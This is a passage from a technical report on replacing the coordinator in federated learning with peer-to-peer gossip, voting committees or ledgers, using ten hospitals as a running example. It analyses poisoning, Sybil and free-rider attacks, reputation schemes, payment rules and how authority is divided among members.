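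The attackers sent models with random noise and claimed to be linked only to one another. As their share rose from 10% to 80%, honest devices' accuracy stayed above 86.2% on one dataset and above 82.9% on the other. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Devices using Krum or either of two robust rules designed for peer-to-peer networks did not consistently beat devices that trained alone. Designers should always include that comparison.

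The results with 80% attackers are less surprising than they look, because each device only needs a model that suits its own user. It can reject every other device's model and still have a useful one. With that many attackers, accuracy fell close to what a device gets by training alone. The attacks were also crude, since the false reports contradicted themselves in every round and random noise is one of the easiest kinds of poisoning to spot. Attackers who report their links truthfully and shift their models only slightly would be a harder test.

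A network without a coordinator also has nobody to announce the start of a round. In the version that Vaishnav and colleagues ran on separate cloud machines, each device started its rounds at agreed clock times. The hospitals could agree, for example, that training starts at 20:00, models are due by 02:00 and everyone averages what has arrived by then. A late hospital misses the round.

The hospitals then rely on their clocks instead of a start signal. A hospital whose clock is wrong, by accident or because an attacker changed its time source, could miss every deadline without noticing. Each hospital should use several independent time sources and put the round number in every signed model, so that its neighbours can spot the error. The deadline must also leave enough time for the slowest hospital.

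### What the tests leave out

Gabrielli and colleagues searched the literature from 2018 to early 2026 and selected 35 systems that replace the coordinator, 23 of them peer-to-peer and 12 based on a blockchain. They found that many studies used small, clean datasets. By their listing, 24 of the 35 systems used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that is easy to learn. Few used medical data. Good results on digits are weak evidence of how well these systems would work for ten hospitals with different scanners and patients.

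Many of the tests also kept the members and links fixed and synchronised the training rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues call for tests in which members come and go, links fail, and attackers adapt to the network and the defence. They also found almost no work on rewarding members for taking part in peer-to-peer training, so a member could use its neighbours' models and contribute little.

Another gap is recovery after the network splits. If two groups of five hospitals train separately for a week, nobody knows whether to average their models when the connection returns. The average of two models that have drifted apart can be worse than either, and one group's model may have been poisoned. The hospitals could test both models and the average on all ten hospitals' scans and continue training from the best.

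Studies also differ in whether they train one shared model, one per cluster or one per participant, and this choice affects which neighbours are useful. Milasheuski and colleagues aimed for a single shared model and found that similar neighbours helped least, whereas Vaishnav and colleagues wanted personal models and gave less weight to peers with very different data.

### When to choose it and how it fails

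Peer-to-peer training makes sense when no operator is acceptable to all members, or when devices can reach only those nearby. Members must accept slightly different models, and each must trust its neighbours at least as much as it would trust a coordinator. If the main worry is an outage, a standby server is simpler. The ten hospitals would do best with a fully connected network, where each sends one masked update to the other nine and computes the sum itself. No one would see another hospital's unmasked update, provided that all the hospitals sign the same list of those still taking part.

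Without a coordinator, nobody sees the whole system, so the hospitals have to look for trouble themselves. Three signs are worth checking in every round:

- **The models drift apart.** Each hospital measures the distance between its model and each neighbour's. Some distance is normal, but it should level off. If it keeps growing, the hospitals can run more gossip steps per round or train for fewer local steps. One hospital that drifts alone may have unusual patients, a fault or a bad neighbour.
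- **The links cluster.** The hospitals record which models actually arrived and recalculate the spectral gap from that record. A falling gap, or two groups that exchange models through a single hospital, means that the network is close to splitting. Adding a link between the groups is the obvious repair.
- **Nobody can name the current model.** If a radiologist reports a dangerous error, the hospitals must be able to say which version each of them uses and which updates went into it. In gossip training, ten hospitals can have ten correct answers.

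To release one model, the hospitals should finish with a full exchange in which each averages the same ten models. They should all add the models in the same order, because the order affects rounding, and then compare fingerprints of their results. If the fingerprints differ, at least one hospital has averaged different models or run different software, and nobody should use the result on patients until they find out why.

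## Replacing the coordinator with a committee or a public ledger

Ten hospitals can check whether they all hold the same model by comparing fingerprints of their copies. If the copies differ, the hospitals must decide which one to use, and a dishonest hospital may tell different members different things. They can settle this by voting, without a coordinator, as long as enough of the voters are honest.

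### Why three liars require seven honest members

Suppose up to $f$ of the $n$ members may lie or stay silent, and a decision counts once $q$ members have voted for it. This number, the quorum, has to meet two conditions:

- Liars must not be able to stop the vote by staying silent, so $q \le n - f$.
- Members must never approve two conflicting models. Any two groups of $q$ members have at least $2q - n$ members in common. If all of these are liars, they can vote for both models, so $2q - n > f$.

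The first condition allows a quorum of at most $n - f$. Substituting this into the second gives $n - 2f > f$, so $n$ must be at least $3f + 1$.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that a committee whose members cannot sign their messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them may be faulty or malicious. Signatures lower this minimum if every message arrives on time. On the internet, where members cannot tell a slow member from a silent one, the minimum of 3f + 1 applies to signed votes too.

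Ten hospitals can therefore tolerate three liars with a quorum of seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is honest and votes only once. With a quorum of six, which is enough if members may crash but never lie, two groups might share just two members, both liars. Tolerating four liars would take thirteen hospitals.

The second condition also set the threshold for masked updates, and the trade-off is the same. A higher quorum makes conflicting decisions harder, but it also lets fewer silent hospitals stop the vote.

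### One round of voting

Any hospital, or the company, can lead a round. The hospitals mask their updates and publish commitments to them, and the leader computes the total.

1. The leader sends everyone the total and a proposal, which contains the round number, the fingerprint of the previous model, the list of hospitals whose updates counted and the fingerprint of the new model.
2. Each hospital checks the total against the commitments, computes the new model itself, compares fingerprints and tests the model on its own scans.
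3. If everything is in order, the hospital signs the proposal and sends this vote to all the others.
4. A hospital that has collected seven matching votes sends a second vote to say so.
5. A hospital that has collected seven second votes treats the model as final and stores its fingerprint with the signatures.

The second vote keeps the hospitals in agreement if the leader fails halfway. Without it, one hospital might collect seven votes and treat the model as final while the others, having seen only five or six, choose a different model under the next leader. The second vote ensures that a model becomes final only when at least four honest hospitals hold proof of the first vote. Any later group of seven includes at least one of those four, and that hospital will not support a conflicting proposal.

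Any two quorums share an honest hospital, so a dishonest leader who sends model A to some hospitals and model B to others cannot get both approved. If neither model gets enough votes within a time limit, the hospitals move on to the next leader. Each voting step takes 90 short messages, whose total size is negligible compared with the model's.

Seven signatures show that seven hospitals accepted the same model, which may still be a bad one. The specialist centre might find that the new model misses its rare disease and vote against it, but the other nine would outvote it. The contract should give a hospital in that position the right to a review.

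### Drawing a committee at random

In a federation of 1,000 members, each voting step would take about a million messages, so large systems usually draw a random committee to vote for everyone. The risk is that the draw picks too many dishonest members. Suppose 20 of 100 members are dishonest. A committee of ten tolerates three, and a random draw picks four or more about 11% of the time:

| Committee size | Liars it tolerates | Chance that one draw exceeds this | Chance of at least one such committee in 100 draws |
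|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 19 | 6 | 4.8% | 99% |
| 31 | 10 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 40 | 13 | 0.26% | 23% |
| 61 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

If a committee of ten needs seven votes to approve a model, four dishonest members can block every decision. They can also get two models approved by sending conflicting messages to two groups of three honest members. Approving a bad model without any honest votes would take seven dishonest members, which happens in about one committee draw in 2,500.

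Rotating the committee does not reduce the average number of bad rounds. Over 100 rounds, a permanent committee of ten has an 11% chance of being bad in every round, while a committee redrawn each round will be bad in about 11. Rotation helps because it gives attackers less time to bribe or hack the members, but it makes a large committee more important.

Nobody should be able to steer the draw that selects the committee. Some designs derive it from the hash of the latest record, so whoever assembles that record can keep making harmless changes, such as slightly altering the timestamp, until the draw suits them. If 11% of draws are favourable, this takes about nine attempts on average. The ten hospitals don't need a draw because they all vote every time.

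### What a ledger adds

A ledger, or blockchain, is a list of records called blocks, each of which includes the hash of the one before. If somebody edits the record of round 30, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in round 31, so members who keep copies will notice.

This gives the hospitals one agreed order of events and a history that nobody can change unnoticed, so the ledger could serve as the board where they post their commitments. A ledger can also run smart contracts, programs that every member executes identically, so a rule such as "no new model with fewer than eight contributors" applies automatically.

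Open ledgers, where nobody knows who the members are, often rely on mining, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner adds the next block. Ten hospitals that know one another need only a shared log, with seven of them signing each entry. They should record fingerprints and commitments in the log and keep updates out of it, because updates can reveal patient data and nobody can delete an entry from everyone's copies.

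A ledger cannot verify whether an update is good, so it permanently records a validly signed poisoned update just as it would any other. Three designs from 2026 try to add this check.

### Competing pools

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) divides the participants into pools. Each pool trains its own candidate model, and the participants adopt the one that scores best on a public test set. If the attackers are all in one pool, its model should not be chosen.

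They tested this on small photographs (CIFAR-10), with 75 participants per round. The attackers mislabelled their data and enlarged their updates to override everyone else's. The final accuracies were:

| Method | No attack | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging, no pools | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain averaging within pools | 96% | 96% | 16% |
| Krum, no pools | 84% | 82% | 84% |
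| Krum within pools | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Pools protect plain averaging as long as at least one pool has no attackers. Once every pool has attackers, all the protection comes from Krum. The pools then add nothing on this dataset, though they added about four points on a clothing dataset. Krum also lowers the score by 13 points when nobody attacks. In the hardest test, at least one pool always had few enough attackers for its rule to work.

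With one pool attacked, the digit recogniser that used Krum within pools gave the attacker's desired answer 78% of the time in the backdoor test, compared with 96% for plain averaging. Its average loss on that test was about 17, and the high loss must come from the other 22% of cases, where the model confidently gave a different answer. When a model picks the desired answer from ten options, it gives that answer a probability of at least a tenth, so its loss is at most 2.3. García-Márquez and colleagues consider the attack a failure because they take the high loss to mean that the model gave the attacker's answer with low confidence.

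The design would suit the ten hospitals badly. With two pools of five, it would discard half of each round's training. The specialist's pool would lose whenever the public test set contained few scans of its rare disease. The party that runs each pool also sees every update in it, so the hospitals would have to trust two coordinators.

### Votes weighted by reputation

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu et al., 2026) gives every member a reputation between 0 and 1, which affects its chance of selection and the weights of its update and vote. After each round, at least three evaluators test a member's update on different parts of a public test set and decide by majority whether it helped.

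The system keeps a count of successes and a count of failures for each participant, both starting at 1. Every round it multiplies both counts by 0.95, then adds 1 to the one that matches the outcome. Reputation is the success count divided by the total, so a newcomer starts at 0.5 and reaches 1.95/2.90, or 0.67, after one good round. A new model needs votes that add up to 67% of all eligible reputation, and a change to the protocol needs 90%.

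Jia and colleagues ran this system on 1,000 cloud machines in nine regions, 200 of which trained the model. When 20% of participants reversed their updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.6%. FLTrust, which needs a central server with its own trusted data, reached 73.1%, and the best decentralised rule reached 71.4%, a gap too small to mean much in single runs. When 300 fake members joined, 84.2% of the system's decisions to accept or reject a model were correct, against 62.8% for the best alternative, though about one in six was still wrong.

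The extra traffic was small, about 2.5 MB per machine over 100 rounds, and voting took 12% longer than in a standard protocol. But reputations took about 50 rounds to clearly separate honest members from unreliable ones, and until then the system performed much like plain averaging.

A patient attacker could exploit the same mechanism by behaving well at first. By the formula above, 50 good rounds bring its reputation to 0.996. The evaluators would then have to catch 13 harmful updates in a row to push that reputation below a newcomer's 0.5. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed this kind of attacker.

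### Votes that others can recheck

A dishonest validator can also vote down honest members, for example to get a rival expelled. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) addresses this by making validators publish the evidence for each vote.

1. Each member publishes a hash of its update and the length of the change in each of the model's four layers.
2. The hash of the previous block assigns four to six validators to the member, which sends its update only to them.
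3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It votes no if at least two layers changed by more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it, or if the update points against the median direction.
4. The validator publishes its vote with the numbers behind it.
5. Anyone can recheck the lengths from the published figures. A rejected member can challenge the direction test, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used.

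If the evidence contradicts a validator's vote, the system permanently expels that validator. A member whose own updates look unusual gets a milder penalty, because an honest hospital with unusual patients could send similar updates. The member loses reputation and may be suspended. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before.

Abed and colleagues tested 20 members training on images of colon tissue. When three, six or nine members voted against every update they received, the system expelled all of those members and no honest ones, and accuracy stayed within two points of normal. The protocol made each round about 8% longer.

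With four members out of 20 sending poisoned updates, they compared PoCQ with two earlier ledger designs. In VBFL, validators retrain each update on their own data. LBFL uses a shorter version of that test and also relies on the amount of data that members report. The counts cover five attacks on participants with differing data:

| Design | Dishonest members excluded, of 20 | Honest members excluded, of 80 |
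|---|---:|---:|
| PoCQ | 8 | 4 |
| VBFL | 12 | 25 |
| LBFL | 12 | 42 |

PoCQ's exclusions were far more accurate, but it missed subtle attacks. It rejected none of the poisoned updates built with Baruch and colleagues' method, which keeps them within the spread of honest updates, though they did little damage when they made up 20% of the total. Combining two attacks did more damage. When six members voted down honest ones and four others sent subtly poisoned updates, the system expelled the six but also suspended four honest members. The poisoners then made up four of the ten remaining members, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

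All three ledger designs collapsed when ten of the 20 members reversed their updates, because the median then no longer reflected the honest members. PoCQ's accuracy fell to 13%, and it rejected 96% of honest updates. The ledger itself may fail sooner, since 20 members can tolerate only six dishonest ones under the quorum rule above. The nine dishonest validators in the test lied about updates but did not attack the ledger, so the test did not check this limit.

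The challenge rule also creates a privacy problem. A hostile hospital could send a bad update, lose the vote and challenge the result, which would force a validator to reveal several honest hospitals' updates. The attacker would lose only some reputation. Even without a challenge, four to six other hospitals see each update unmasked.

### Training large models on strangers' computers

Open-membership projects use similar machinery for a different purpose. They train language models on public text, and the participants contribute computing power instead of private data. Four runs give an idea of the scale:

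| Run | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Admission |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 at a time | Approved list |
| Consilience, on Nous Research's Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not reported | Approved list |
| Covenant-72B, by Templar on the Bittensor blockchain | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 per round | Open |
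| Pluralis-8B, on the Agora system | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 | Open, with screening |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The score is good for a model trained over ordinary internet links, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

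Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors could help train Covenant-72B. A validator decided which updates counted. It measured how much a participant's update changed the model's loss on a small sample of text, and compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on random text. An update trained on the assigned text should improve the model more on that text, so a participant whose update did better on random text, perhaps because it was copied from someone else, got a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 were accepted.

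This check samples the result without repeating the training. A stricter method is recomputation, in which someone else reruns part of a participant's training from the same model and text. A checker who reruns a random 5% of rounds has a 92% chance of catching a participant who fakes 50 rounds (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

If the participant disputes the result, a referee can settle the dispute by rerunning a single training step. Suppose the two sides disagree about the outcome of 1,000 steps. They compare fingerprints of their models at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. After ten comparisons they have found the step where they diverge, and the referee reruns that step. This works only if both sides get exactly the same numbers from the same inputs, which is difficult because different processors round differently.

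None of these checks would work fully for the hospitals. A validator could test updates on shared scans, but without the private scans it could not compare a hospital's results on its own patients with its results on other patients, and a referee could not rerun the training. When participants train on public text, another can also take over the share of one that leaves, but nobody can replace the specialist centre's 45 scans.

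### Where control remains

In April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company claimed that Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, still held authority over the network. Unchained reports that it also accused Steeves of suspending the payments that were the team's income. These are one side's allegations, but a ledger would not prevent such a suspension if one person could change its rules.

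Pluralis-8B's training relied on central services from the start. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training continued despite this turnover because each of the model's seven stages ran on many machines. But a single service, the Authorizer, admitted every machine, checked that it ran the official software, and issued credentials that expired unless renewed. If the Authorizer went down for longer than a credential lasted, machines could no longer prove to one another that they belonged to the run.

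Pluralis, the company behind the system, also ran the first and last stages, and contributors sent their weights to its machines for averaging. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever holds the whole model, but Pluralis's services also store the checkpoints, so the company could presumably assemble it.

Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract that acts as the authority on the state of the run, as Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains. Some participants act as witnesses and confirm which results they received. If too few witnesses remain, training pauses until more join, according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that computer owners are screened centrally during the test phase and that open access is planned for later.

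The hospitals should look for the same centres in any design that a supplier calls decentralised:

| Centre | What it controls | What the hospitals can do |
|---|---|---|
| The smart contract's administrator | Every rule, if one key can replace the contract | Require seven hospitals' signatures for any change |
| The client software | What every member computes and checks | Have each hospital compile the version it reviewed |
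| The evaluation data | Which updates look good | Include scans from every hospital, and report rare diseases separately |
| The storage and averaging machines | Whether updates arrive, and who can read them | Keep copies at several hospitals, and mask the updates |
| Concentrated voting power | Every decision | Count owners and administrators, not just members |

The last of these is easy to miss because it doesn't show up in the software. If four of the ten hospitals belong to the same group and share an IT department, whoever controls that department has four votes, one more than a quorum of seven can tolerate.

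## Setting rules for membership, reward and authority

Thresholds, quorums and robust averages all count members and assume that each one is a separate party. Four hospitals that share an IT department are not fully separate, and an attacker who can invent members is counted many times.

### One party posing as many

John Douceur of Microsoft Research named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He asked what members can do if no authority vouches for anyone and they can only test one another, for example with puzzles that take a computer some effort. He proved that such tests always leave gaps:

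- An attacker with the resources of five ordinary members can pass as five members.
- Unless members test all newcomers at the same moment, an attacker can use one computer to pass the test for one invented identity after another, without limit.
- If members accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for as many invented members as it likes.

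Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions such as all members having nearly equal resources.

Suppose one of the ten hospitals is dishonest and can enrol hospitals that do not exist. It needs only a few to defeat the protections described so far:

| Protection | What it tolerates among ten hospitals | Invented hospitals that defeat it |
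|---|---|---:|
| Masks with a threshold of eight | Five colluders | 3, if the company helps |
| Voting, with a quorum that fits the group's size | Three liars | 4 |
| Median of the updates | Four dishonest hospitals | 8 |

If one dishonest hospital in a group of ten invents four more, for example, the group has 14 members, five of them dishonest, but its votes can tolerate only four. Invented members also give a hospital more weight in plain averaging. If one of the ten hospitals enrols twice, it supplies two of eleven updates, so its share rises from 10% to 18%.

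### Making identities expensive

With certificates, an authority checks that an organisation exists and then signs its public key. This suits hospitals, because anyone can look them up in a register of licensed hospitals. But the authority can also certify members that don't exist. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which administrators use FLARE's dashboard to create a signed startup kit for each bank, with its certificate and login details. Whoever controls the dashboard therefore decides who is a member. NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw in the dashboard in April 2026.

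The ten hospitals can take this power away from any single administrator. Each hospital's software should accept a new member list only if seven current members have signed it. A certificate does not show who owns or runs a hospital, so the contract should require members to declare common owners and shared administrators, and give each group of linked hospitals one vote.

Hardware attestation uses a key from the manufacturer to tie an identity to a chip or phone, so an attacker has to pay for every identity. At $25 per phone, a thousand identities cost $25,000, which would deter a prankster but not a well-funded attacker. Attestation is less useful for counting organisations, since one company can rent many servers with trusted hardware.

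Members can also pay a deposit, which they lose if the others catch them cheating. Suppose a cheat saves an amount $s$ per round, and checks catch it with probability $p$. A member who cares only about money has no reason to cheat if the deposit $D$ satisfies

$$pD > (1-p)\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D > s\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the checks cover a random 5% of rounds, the deposit must be more than 19 times what a cheat saves per round.

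Deposits have two weaknesses. First, false alarms can penalize honest members. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest rounds, an honest hospital has a 63% chance of losing its deposit at least once in 100 rounds. Second, attackers who escape detection get their money back. A thousand fake members with deposits of $1,000 each tie up $1 million, but at 5% annual interest this costs the attacker only about $4,200 a month. For ten known hospitals, a penalty clause in the contract serves the same purpose without tying up money.

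### Members that contribute nothing

Even a genuine member may prefer to free-ride, which means letting the others do the work and still receiving the model. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to label a scan, labeling 1,000 scans takes 167 hours. A hospital can save that time by sending made-up updates.

The simplest way to free-ride is to send an update of zero. If the other nine hospitals send 1.0 for some parameter, the average is 0.9, so training slows a little and nobody notices. A free-rider that also claims 9,000 records does more harm, because its weight rises to one half and the average falls to 0.5.

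*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes a better disguise, in which the free-rider subtracts the previous round's shared model from the current one and submits the difference. This difference is the average of last round's honest updates, so it looks like an honest update. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) shows that the shared model can still converge when free-riders return it with a little noise added, so checking its accuracy may not reveal them.

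Secure aggregation hides these tricks from the coordinator, but the hospitals can check the records behind the updates. An auditor picks 50 random entries from the list of scans a hospital says it trained on and looks them up in that hospital's archive. If 5% of the entries are fake, the auditor has a 92% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs legal access to patient records, so it may have to be someone on the hospital's own staff.

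Another approach is to make the shared model less useful to a member without data. MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained a model together, did this by splitting the network in two. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, the companies trained the lower part (the trunk) together, while each kept a private upper part (the head) for its own laboratory tests. A company that contributed nothing would still get the trunk, but it would have no data to train a head.

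### Paying members by contribution

Some federations want to reward members in proportion to what they contribute, and the usual measure is the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a starting model scores 50 points. Training on hospital A's data raises the score to 70, training on hospital B's data raises it to 60, and training on both raises it to 76. A adds 20 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. B adds 10 or 6, so its value is 8, and the two values sum to the full gain of 26.

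With $n$ members, the Shapley value of member $i$ averages what it adds over every order in which the members could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all members, $S$ is a group that joined before member $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained on that group's data.

Ten hospitals form 1,024 possible groups, so an exact calculation takes up to 1,024 training runs. Researchers use approximations, such as sampling some of the orders or recombining updates from a single run. But the evaluator then needs either individual updates or results with and without a particular hospital, and secure aggregation is designed to hide this information. A trusted execution environment could do the calculation and release only the scores.

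Whoever chooses the test set also influences the payments. The ten hospitals have 60 scans of a rare disease among 10,000, so a test set of 2,000 would contain about 12 of them. If the specialist centre's data help the model recognise nine of these instead of three, overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Unless the hospitals score each diagnosis separately, the centre would earn almost nothing for the contribution that the others need most.

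The timing of scoring also matters. *Project AIKYA* (Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues) reports a trial by J.P. Morgan and BNY in which each bank started with a model for a different type of unusual payment. After the first merge, both banks' models became worse at detecting both types, but by the fourth round the shared model detected both well. A score based on the first round would have penalized each bank for making the model worse.

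### Inflating a score

A hospital can earn more by enrolling twice with the same data. If A does this, the three members can join in six orders, and B comes first in only two of them instead of half. B therefore adds 10 points a third of the time and 6 points otherwise, for an average of 7.33. A's two identities share the remaining 18.67. As A adds more copies, its total approaches 20 and B's approaches 6.

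Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) pointed out this weakness in *A Marketplace for Data* and proposed a penalty that shrinks a member's score when its data resemble someone else's. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied how well several payment rules resist such copying. One of them is the Banzhaf value, the plain average of what a member adds to every possible group of the others. For hospital A, the rules work out as follows:

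| Payment rule | A enrols once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value | 18 | 18.67 | 19 |
| Shapley value, halved for each exact copy | 18 | 9.33 | 4.75 |
| Banzhaf value | 18 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled to pay out all 26 points | 18 | 18.72 | 17.55 |

The penalty removes the incentive to copy, but it also reduces payments to honest hospitals that happen to have similar patients. An attacker can try to avoid it by altering the copied scans slightly. Under the Banzhaf value, a participant gains nothing from submitting one copy and loses money by submitting more, but the payments no longer add up to the total gain. If the federation scales them up to pay out the whole budget, a single copy becomes profitable again.

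A hospital can also cheat without a second identity, by training on the test scans if it knows them, or by giving a rival an unfairly low score if it helps to evaluate others.

Ten hospitals therefore don't need the trouble that scores bring. They know one another, so a duplicate would be obvious, and each mainly wants a better model. They could share the running costs equally and pay a fixed fee for each labelled scan that passes the audit, with a higher fee for rare diseases. Some companies barter instead. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. This is easy to administer, but the members depend on a competitor's terms.

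### Dividing authority among the ten hospitals

The company that runs the coordinator began with seven jobs, and the hospitals do not have to leave them all with one supplier. They can divide authority so that no single party can ruin the project by misusing its position, losing its password or refusing to cooperate:

| Duty | Who holds it | What the split prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
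| Hosting | The company and two hospitals, with one replica each | The company ending the project by switching off its servers | Two hospitals must maintain a server |
| Key shares | All ten hospitals, with eight needed | The company reading an update, or one absent hospital stopping a round | Three absences stop a round |
| Code approval | Engineers from two hospitals; every hospital compiles the approved version itself | A company employee sending out an altered program | Days of delay for each version |
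| Admission and expulsion | Any seven hospitals | Anyone enrolling invented members or removing a rival alone | A harmful member stays until seven agree |
| Release of the model | Any seven hospitals, after tests at all ten | The company adding a backdoor after the last round, or one hospital blocking release | Slower release, and shared blame for errors |
| Audit | An outside firm that can read the logs but change nothing | The company checking its own work | A fee, and another party with sensitive logs |
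| Exit | Each hospital for itself, with a copy of the model and records | The company or a majority trapping a member | The others must reset their thresholds |

The division of duties fails if one party holds two duties that should check each other. If the company both hosts the coordinator and admits members, it can group one real hospital with fake ones and work out that hospital's update from the sum. If the same engineers approve the code and release the model, they can plant a backdoor and approve it themselves. The hospitals should therefore extend their list of people who could control the coordinator to cover all seven duties, and look for anyone who appears under more than one.

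If intruders take over one hospital's server, the others need a faster response than expulsion, because collecting seven signatures can take days. Any two hospitals could be allowed to suspend a member for 72 hours, and only a vote could extend the suspension. To prevent harassment of a rival, the contract should limit each pair to one suspension of the same member per quarter. The accused member does not vote on its own expulsion, so expelling it takes seven votes from the other nine.

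Exit rules matter most when a hospital leaves in anger. If the other nine keep the threshold at eight, they can tolerate only one absence per round. Lowering it to seven lets them tolerate two and still withstand four colluding hospitals. The contract should also settle whether a departing hospital can demand that the others remove its influence on the model, which would take the same kind of rollback as removing a poisoned update.

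### Delay and blame

Every signature takes time, and the total depends mainly on the rule for collecting them. Suppose a signer takes two days on average, with some answering within hours and a few taking a week or more. If the response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the average waits are:

| Who must sign | Average wait |
|---|---:|
| One named person | 2.0 days |
| Two named people | 3.0 days |
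| Any seven of ten | 2.2 days |
| All ten | 5.9 days |

Requiring signatures from any seven of the ten hospitals is hardly slower than relying on one person, because nobody has to wait for the slowest three. Requiring all ten takes almost three times as long and gives every hospital a veto. When seven signatures are enough, four hospitals must refuse to block a decision.

Approving a new program and then releasing a new model takes about five days, which is acceptable for a diagnostic model but too slow for a security fix such as FLARE 2.7.2. In an emergency, any hospital should be able to disconnect itself at once. The two code reviewers should be able to approve the fix on their own, and seven hospitals should confirm it afterwards.

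Divided authority also makes it harder to say who is responsible. If the model misses a tumour, the company can blame the engineers who approved the code, the engineers can blame the hospitals that released the model, and the hospitals can blame the auditor who raised no objection. The contract should therefore name one accountable person for each duty, even where several people must sign.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data are its controllers. Joint controllers must agree on who fulfils which obligation, and patients can assert their rights against any of them. *AI and federated learning*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that federated learning may raise questions of joint controllership. The ten hospitals should settle these questions before the first round and name one hospital as the contact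 for patients.

### Ten drug companies

MELLODDY is the best-known federation between direct competitors. According to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), its platform trained models over three years on data about more than 20 million small molecules from over 40,000 biological tests. Each company had its own node, and a separate node, the model dispatcher, combined the updates. The project used secure aggregation for the models' shared trunk. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, the nodes ran in several accounts on Amazon's cloud, and the project turned each partner's role into a set of technical permissions.

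The companies did not even want one another to know which molecules they had in common, so they could not compare molecules across companies, which normally helps researchers divide data into training and test sets. Ten hospitals may face the same problem if some patients have visited two of them, because one hospital could test the model on a patient whose scans another had used for training.

All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports improvements of 4% and 2%, measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score that was closed. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1, a 4% improvement would bring it to about 0.71. The share of predictions the models could make with confidence rose more, by a median of 12%.

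The blogger hdpharm, who took part in some of the earliest discussions, recalls in *Paper comment* (2023) that starting the project was painful. The gains would have to justify that effort as well as the cost of running the platform. Drug companies are still trying federated learning. Five are running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and similar drugs, and the software company Apheris reports that five companies have trained a version of OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, inside their own systems.

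### Banks looking for payment fraud

Banks have a clear reason to cooperate, because each sees only some types of fraud. Roth and colleagues, from NVIDIA, three banks and a security company, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each. About one transaction in 200 was fraudulent, and no bank saw every type of fraud during training. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms:

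| Training | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 |
| Federated averaging | 0.903 |
| All data in one place | 0.925 |

Much of the improvement came from types of fraud that a bank had never seen in its own data. This is a strong argument for joining a federation, but Roth and colleagues did not test its rules against dishonest members. They assumed that all participants were honest and did not test poisoning. They suggest adding secure aggregation to address that assumption, but hiding the updates would make a dishonest bank harder to find.

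The set-up also concentrated authority. One server combined the updates and ran on NVIDIA's cloud alongside all five simulated banks. One dashboard issued the startup kits and distributed the training program to every site. A separate tracking server collected each site's results and model checkpoints. If a real federation copied that arrangement, anyone with access to the tracking server could study individual banks' models, even if the coordinator used secure aggregation. The hospitals should check their own logging tools for the same leak.

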